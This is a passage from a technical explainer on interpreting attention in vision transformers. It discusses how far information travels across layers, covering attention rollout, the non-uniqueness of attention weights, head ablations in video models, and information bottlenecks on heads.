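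But effective attention isn't well suited to measuring distance, because its weights don't always sum to 1 and some can be negative. The three numbers above sum to 0.86. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) accepts that the ambiguity exists for relatively long inputs, and defines a unique version, called "efficient" attention, that still sums to 1. Kobayashi and colleagues object that effective attention only separates weight that cancels from weight that doesn't, and ignores the vectors' lengths.

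### Could the head produce the other weights?

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, pointed out that a head can't produce every possible set of weights. If its queries and keys have 64 dimensions, its table of scores has a rank of at most 64, meaning that at most 64 of the rows can be combined to give all the others. The head can produce alternative weights only if they come from a table of scores that also has a rank of at most 64.

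To see how often this happens, they trained a small text classifier and took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they constructed 1,000 sets of alternative weights that left the output unchanged. Every set required scores of a higher rank than the head could produce.

This weakens the original argument but doesn't refute it. Bhardwaj and colleagues built the alternatives from random combinations. Random tables nearly always have the highest possible rank, so the experiment could easily have missed alternatives that the head can produce. They also proved that alternatives within the limit exist for the raw scores before the softmax, and still consider attention weights prone to being non-unique.

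We can roughly estimate the remaining freedom by counting unknowns. For one image in ViT-Base, a head's queries and keys contain 2 × 197 × 64 = 25,216 numbers, of which about 4,160 are redundant because they can change without affecting the attention weights. Keeping all 197 outputs the same imposes 12,608 conditions, which leaves about 8,400 independent changes. If the head could produce any weights, there would be 26,004 (132 for each query), so the limit on rank removes about two thirds of the freedom for a single image.

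Across many images, a head's outputs probably leave no freedom to vary its attention weights. The head computes its queries and keys for every image with the same two learned matrices, which contain about 98,000 numbers in ViT-Base, and matching its outputs on eight images imposes more conditions than that. Another head with the same value vectors could match this head's outputs on one image while attending over quite different distances, but it could hardly do so on a whole dataset.

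Bhardwaj and colleagues also changed the architecture to remove the ambiguity. They lengthened each head's value vectors from 64 numbers to 512, the length of a full token, and added the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them. The weights were then unique for reviews of up to roughly 380 tokens, and accuracy on ten text collections was similar or better in most cases. A full token in ViT-Base has 768 numbers, more than enough for its 197 tokens.

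Two sets of weights that give the same output for one image can still respond differently to a change in a patch's value. In the three-patch example, raising the distant patch's value from 3 to 4 while keeping the weights fixed would increase the output by 0.05 with weights A and by 0.45 with weights B. The longer mean attention distance of weights B therefore reflects a greater sensitivity to the distant patch's value, which can't be determined from the output for a single image.

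## How far information travels across layers

A head's attention weights and value vectors describe what it moves in one layer, but not where that content came from in earlier layers. Suppose patches A, B and C are in a row. In the first layer, B takes content from A, and in the second, C takes content from B. C now contains information from two patches away, although neither head attended farther than one patch.

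After the first layer, the key's position is only where the content was last held, and the content may have come from elsewhere in the image. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, traced recurring features in CLIP's ViT-L/14 back to the parts of the image that caused them. In deeper layers, a feature was often strongest at a token far from the part of the image that caused it. One feature, which they labelled "Despair", was strongest in a patch of background but was caused by spilled pills elsewhere in the image. A head that takes this feature from an adjacent patch has a short attention distance, even though the information comes from much farther away.

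To check their tracing, they put patches back onto a blank image one at a time. A feature generally recovered faster when they started with the patches they had traced it to rather than the patches where it was strongest.

### How short steps add up

Twelve layers of heads that attend only to adjacent patches can carry information up to twelve patches. How far it typically travels depends on whether the layers all move it in the same direction. The table compares three twelve-layer networks, ignoring the edges of the image. In each network, all the heads in a layer have the same attention pattern, and every head has a mean attention distance of exactly one patch.

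| Where each patch attends | Average distance covered, attention alone | Average distance covered if tokens also keep half of their earlier state |
|---|---|---|
| The patch to the left | 12 patches | 6 patches |
| Evenly to the four direct neighbours | 3.1 patches | 2.2 patches |
| Left in odd layers, right in even layers | 0 patches | 1.4 patches |

A plot of mean attention distance would be identical for all three networks.

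In the network that attends to all four neighbours, content spreads as a random walk. If $s_k$ is the step taken in layer $k$, the average squared distance after twelve layers is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \sum_{k=1}^{12} s_k \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{12} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert s_k \rVert^2 + \sum_{k \neq l} \mathbb{E}\,[s_k \cdot s_l] = 12$$

Each step has length 1, so the first sum is 12. The second is zero because a step is as likely to go against an earlier one as along with it. The typical distance is therefore $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5 patches. (This is the root mean square, which is slightly higher than the plain average of 3.1.)

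Convolutional networks follow the same rule. Luo and colleagues proved that the theoretical receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers $n$, but that the effective receptive field grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ if all layers share the same weights. In the networks they built to test this, the effective receptive field grew as $n^{0.56}$. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) likewise treats each layer as one step of diffusion.

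The square root is a useful reference value, but trained networks can exceed it. Luo and colleagues found that training a segmentation network increased the diameter of its effective receptive field from 100 pixels to almost 150, compared with a theoretical 505. Vision transformers could exceed it by more, because some of their heads attend at a fixed offset. If heads in successive layers share the same offset, the distance information travels grows linearly with depth.

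Residual connections usually shorten the distance information travels, because they keep part of each token's content in place. If each token keeps 90% of its earlier state and takes 10% from a neighbour at each layer, content moves 1.2 steps on average over twelve layers. Even if every head attends to the left, so that steps never cancel out, 97% of the final token comes from within three patches.

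MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* makes the stronger claim that when a transformer's attention covers only a sliding window of nearby tokens, dilution and residual connections keep its effective reach proportional to one window, however many layers it has. The arithmetic above doesn't quite support this, because the average number of steps still rises with depth and would be twelve with 120 layers. But in a network with 12 or 24 layers, the residual connections could easily prevent local heads from moving much information across the image.

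### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to estimate how much each input token contributes to a token in a later layer. They average the attention matrices of a layer's heads into a single matrix $A_\ell$, then mix it equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual connection. Multiplying the results for all layers gives the rollout matrix:

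$$R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2\, \hat{A}_1, \qquad \hat{A}_\ell = 0.5\,A_\ell + 0.5\,I$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ sums over every path from input token $j$ to final token $i$. With two layers, it is $\sum_k (\hat{A}_2)_{ik} (\hat{A}_1)_{kj}$, where $k$ is the intermediate token that content passes through. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) works through such an example.

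To test rollout, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer language model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced the words of a sentence one at a time with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the prediction changed. The last layer's attention from the class token had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, while rollout had 0.71. Rollout's advantage was much smaller in a larger model that classified sentences by sentiment. There, the correlation with a different, gradient-based measure of importance was 0.09 for last-layer attention and 0.13 for rollout.

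*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) uses rollout to map the class token's attention in vision transformers on a 14 × 14 grid, because maps from single layers can misrepresent how information flows through the whole network.

Replacing $A_{ij}$ with the rollout weight $R_{ij}$ in the formula for mean attention distance would give a distance for the whole network. The last column of the table above shows this distance for the three example networks. In a real model, the class token and any registers would have to stay in the matrices until after the multiplication, because information can pass through them between two distant patches in two steps. They could then be removed from $R$ and each row rescaled to sum to 1.

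*LIG* (2026) points out that rollout ignores the size of the value vectors and everything the MLPs do. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, note that it assumes attention combines linearly from layer to layer. Averaging the heads also loses information, since a head in one layer may use what one earlier head added and ignore the rest. Because the matrices have no negative entries, rollout also can't represent a layer cancelling what an earlier layer wrote.

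The equal split between attention and the residual connection can also be badly wrong. If every head attends evenly to all 196 patches, rollout after twelve layers gives a token's own patch a share of 0.53% and every other patch 0.51%, so the token keeps almost no connection to its own position. If tokens instead keep 90% of their state at each layer, their own patch's share is 29%. This fits much better with Raghu and colleagues' finding that final tokens from the interior of the image still resemble their own patch most.

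Abnar and Zuidema themselves advise caution because of these simplifying assumptions. With similar caution, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the token states change.

### Disturbing one token in a video model

A more direct way to find how far information travels is to change one token slightly and measure how much the others change in each layer. The result includes the effects of the MLPs, the value vectors and the residual connections at their actual strengths.

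Yang and colleagues did this in V-JEPA, a video transformer that learned to predict the features of hidden parts of a video. It has 24 layers of 16 heads. Each token stands for a patch of the image over a short slice of time, and each slice has a 14 × 14 grid. They calculated each head's mean attention distance separately in space and in time, so a head that attends only to the same grid position in other slices has a spatial distance of 0.

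They ranked all 384 heads by spatial distance and compared a network that kept only the half with the shortest distances to one that kept only the half with the longest. They removed a head by replacing its output with the average of that output over all training videos and positions, so that it no longer transmitted anything specific to the video or position.

The measurement used 174 videos and had four steps.

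1. Take the central token of the input and choose a direction in which to change it. The size of the change, $\epsilon$, is 2% of the token's length.
2. Run the network once with the change added and once with it subtracted.
3. For every token $i$ in every layer $\ell$, calculate how far apart the two resulting states are, divided by $2\epsilon$:

$$g_\ell(i) = \frac{\lVert F_\ell^{+}(i) - F_\ell^{-}(i) \rVert}{2\epsilon}$$

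4. Repeat this for four directions, and average over directions and videos.

Yang and colleagues then looked at the 52 tokens around the edge of the grid in the same time slice as the disturbed token, all at least six patches from the centre. For each one, they divided the response in the local half by the response in the global half, and averaged the 52 ratios.

In the early layers, the global half produced stronger responses at the edge, as expected from its longer attention distances. The local half's responses gradually caught up and became stronger in deeper layers. By the last layer, the local half's responses extended to distant parts of the image and to other slices of time, even though heads with short attention distances in space also tend to have short distances in time.

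In this model, the half of the heads with the shortest distances is enough to carry a disturbance across the image. This is good evidence that a network of fairly local heads isn't confined to local information. It is weaker evidence that local heads carry information across the image better than global ones, because the global half's responses were weaker overall, not just at the edge. If the local half amplified every change by 5% more per layer than the global half did, its responses would be about three times as strong after 24 layers, both near the source and far away. Dividing the response at the edge by the response next to the disturbed token would separate reach from general amplification.

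The two halves also differ in depth, because heads with short distances are more common in V-JEPA's middle layers. The local half therefore keeps more heads from those layers, and the global half keeps more from the early and late layers. Choosing the eight heads with the shortest distances and the eight with the longest within each layer would remove this difference. "Local" is also relative, since a head just below the median could still send much of its attention across the image.

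### Removing the most local heads

The same study also tested how much the model's performance depends on its local heads. The main task was to recognise ten kinds of action, such as throwing, folding and pouring. After removing a set of heads, Yang and colleagues averaged the model's output tokens for each video and trained a new linear classifier on the averages.

The local heads were compared with the heads that were most important individually. Each of 3,000 trials removed a random quarter of all heads, and a head's importance was estimated as the average loss of accuracy over the trials that removed it.

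They also tested whether a fixed attention pattern could replace the removed heads. For each head, they averaged the attention matrices over videos, then averaged the weights of all pairs of tokens with the same offset in space and time. The resulting kernel resembles a convolution's window. The head still passes on the current video's value vectors, but its attention weights no longer depend on the video.

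| Quarter of heads removed | Accuracy lost | Share of the loss that fixed kernels recovered | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest spatial distances | 43.6 points | 56% | 19 points |
| Most important individually | 34.3 points | 27% | 25 points |

Removing the most local quarter of heads was worse than removing the heads with the highest individual scores. This can happen when heads compensate for one another. A random trial that removes one local head removes, on average, only about 24 of the other 95 in the most local quarter, so most of its possible substitutes remain. Removing all 96 together leaves few substitutes. A head can therefore have a low individual score even though it belongs to a group the network needs.

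The kernels recovered more than half of the loss from removing local heads, so much of what these heads do is gather information from fixed nearby positions. For the quarter of heads with the shortest distances in time, the kernels recovered 75% of the loss.

Averaging attention weights over pairs with the same offset doesn't change the mean attention distance, because all those pairs are equally far apart. Only the final rescaling near the edges can change it, and this effect should be small for local heads. The kernels therefore have nearly the same mean distances as the heads they replace, yet accuracy is still 19 points lower. The remaining loss must come from how attention varies with the video and the position, which mean distance doesn't capture.

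These accuracy losses don't prove that local heads matter for carrying information over long distances through successive layers. The classifier averages all tokens, so it combines information from the whole video even if none has travelled between distant tokens. Local heads could, for example, be essential for detecting small movements, and removing them would then lower accuracy even if they didn't help information travel far.

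Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks cover only small subsets of the video collections and rely on linear classifiers. The action test has 280 videos, so the gap between 43.6 and 34.3 points corresponds to 26 videos. They also note that removing heads and disturbing tokens can show dependencies but don't fully identify the route information takes.

Results from the other three models partly support the ablation result. Removing the most local quarter of heads reduced accuracy on the action task more than removing the most important quarter did in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2, and by about the same amount in VideoMAE. On a second task, recognising activities that involve musical instruments and similar objects, the loss was comparable or greater in all three. In all four models, heads with shorter spatial distances also tended to be individually more important for the action task.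 But Yang and colleagues report the disturbance and kernel experiments only for V-JEPA, so it isn't clear whether local steps add up in the same way in the other models.

Image models can still need direct long-range attention. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested whether vision transformers could recognise objects from the arrangement of their parts. It restricted attention to patches either inside or outside a radius of one or two patches, leaving the class token unrestricted. In a model that did well on the task, allowing only distant attention changed the representation very little, while allowing only nearby attention disrupted it, most of all in the intermediate layers. This suggests that short steps could not fully replace long ones in that model. A ViT-B/16 that did worse on the task depended less on long-range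 attention.

These results are compatible with the video experiments because Yang and colleagues removed whole heads, while the masks blocked individual connections in heads of every kind. A head with a short mean distance can still send a small share of its attention far away, and a mask would block that share.

### Limiting what each head can transmit

None of these methods measures how much information a head passes on. Murphy made this quantity explicit by training a small vision transformer (twelve layers of three heads) that is penalized for communication between patches. Each of its 36 heads has an information bottleneck between its output and the token that receives it.

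For each patch, the bottleneck turns the head's output $\Delta$ into the mean and variance of a few bell-shaped distributions. It draws a random sample $z$ from them, and a second small network converts the sample back into an output the token can receive. If the distributions are the same for every patch, the sample is noise and carries no information about the patch. To transmit information, the head has to move the mean or reduce the variance for some patches.

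The cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between the patch's distribution $q(z \mid \Delta)$ and a fixed standard one, $p(z)$. It limits the information transmitted because

$$I(\Delta; z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \Delta)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

where $I(\Delta; z)$ is the information that the sample contains about the head's output and $q(z)$ is the average distribution over all patches. A KL divergence is never negative, so the average cost can't be lower than the information transmitted.

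The KL divergence from a standard normal prior can be much higher than the amount of information a head transmits. Suppose a head encodes one of two equally likely messages as a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 2 or −2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}(4 + 0.25 - 1 - \ln 0.25) \approx 2.3$ nats, or 3.3 bits, but the message carries at most one bit.

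During training, Murphy added the total communication, multiplied by a factor $\beta$, to the classification error, so a larger $\beta$ penalizes communication more. Accuracy rises with the amount of communication, from 69.2% without attention to 78.2% for an ordinary model. With about one nat per patch, accuracy is three or four points higher than without attention.

The model without attention passes no information between patches. It still classifies more than two thirds of the images correctly by processing each patch separately and averaging the results. The top predictions for the patches of a single image often span more than 50 classes. Good accuracy on a task like this is therefore weak evidence that a network moves information over long distances.

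At the highest penalty that Murphy examined closely ($\beta = 10$), only one head, in the last layer, still transmitted an appreciable amount of information. It seems to detect repetition by attending to patches elsewhere in the image that resemble the query and marking the query as part of a repeated pattern. To test this, Murphy copied a randomly chosen patch to 4, 16 or 64 other places in each of 1,024 images. The more copies, the more the head's message shifted, and its attention concentrated on the copies. Three models trained from different random starting values all developed a head that seems to respond to repetition.

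Murphy doesn't report mean attention distances, but a head that attends to similar patches would be hard to describe by its mean distance. In a photograph of a lawn, the patches most similar to a patch of grass are often right beside it. In an image where copies of a patch are scattered at random, the copies are on average about as far away as any other patch. The head does the same thing in both cases, but its mean distance depends on the image.

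The difference between attending and communicating is also unusually clear in this model. All 36 heads have attention weights, so all 36 would appear on a plot of mean attention distance. But 35 of them transmit almost nothing, so their distances don't measure how far information travels. The remaining head receives tokens that still contain only their own patches, so its attention distance is also the distance the information travels.

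Four heads are active with $\beta = 4$, fourteen with $\beta = 1$, and all 36 with $\beta = 0.01$. Of the four heads active with $\beta = 4$, one in the last layer responds to repetition too, but another in the second-to-last layer shows no consistent response to the copies.

An ordinary vision transformer may work quite differently, because its training does not penalise communication and so does not favour low-information messages or inactive heads. The penalised models may communicate repetition first because it takes very little information to transmit, not because it is especially important in an ordinary model. When Murphy compared the four active heads at $\beta = 4$ with the fourteen at $\beta = 1$, few matched closely, although one head in the seventh layer transmitted something similar to the repetition signal.

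Even with no penalty on communication ($\beta = 0$), the bottlenecks lowered accuracy by about one point relative to the unmodified model. Murphy also left out CutMix, because pasting images together would distort the patch statistics. Santiago Toledo and Martínez found very local heads only in models trained with CutMix, so leaving it out could affect attention distances independently of the bottlenecks.

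### Heads that rebuild position

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* gives another case where short attention distances may serve a long-range purpose. The study switched off rotary position encoding in the first six layers of four models and restored it in the last six. By the final layer, the models had rebuilt 50% to 71% of the lost spatial structure (the tendency of nearby patches to have similar states). The study then left the rotations off in one head at a time to identify which heads contributed most to this recovery.

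The rebuilding heads attended to nearer patches than the heads that matter most for carrying position in normal use. The gap in distance ranged from 4% to 80% of the largest difference between any two heads in the same model. If absolute position comes from the image's border, patches in the middle need information from several patches away. That information could pass inward from patch to patch in short steps, which would explain why the rebuilding heads don't need to attend far, but the study doesn't test this.

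The study gives another reason for caution, besides the small number of heads it compared. The score for carrying position depends on the first four layers and the score for rebuilding it on the last six, so the two rankings describe different sets of weights. In one model, the best rebuilding head ranked eleventh of twelve for carrying position to the fifth layer, but second when the study measured carrying at the final layer.
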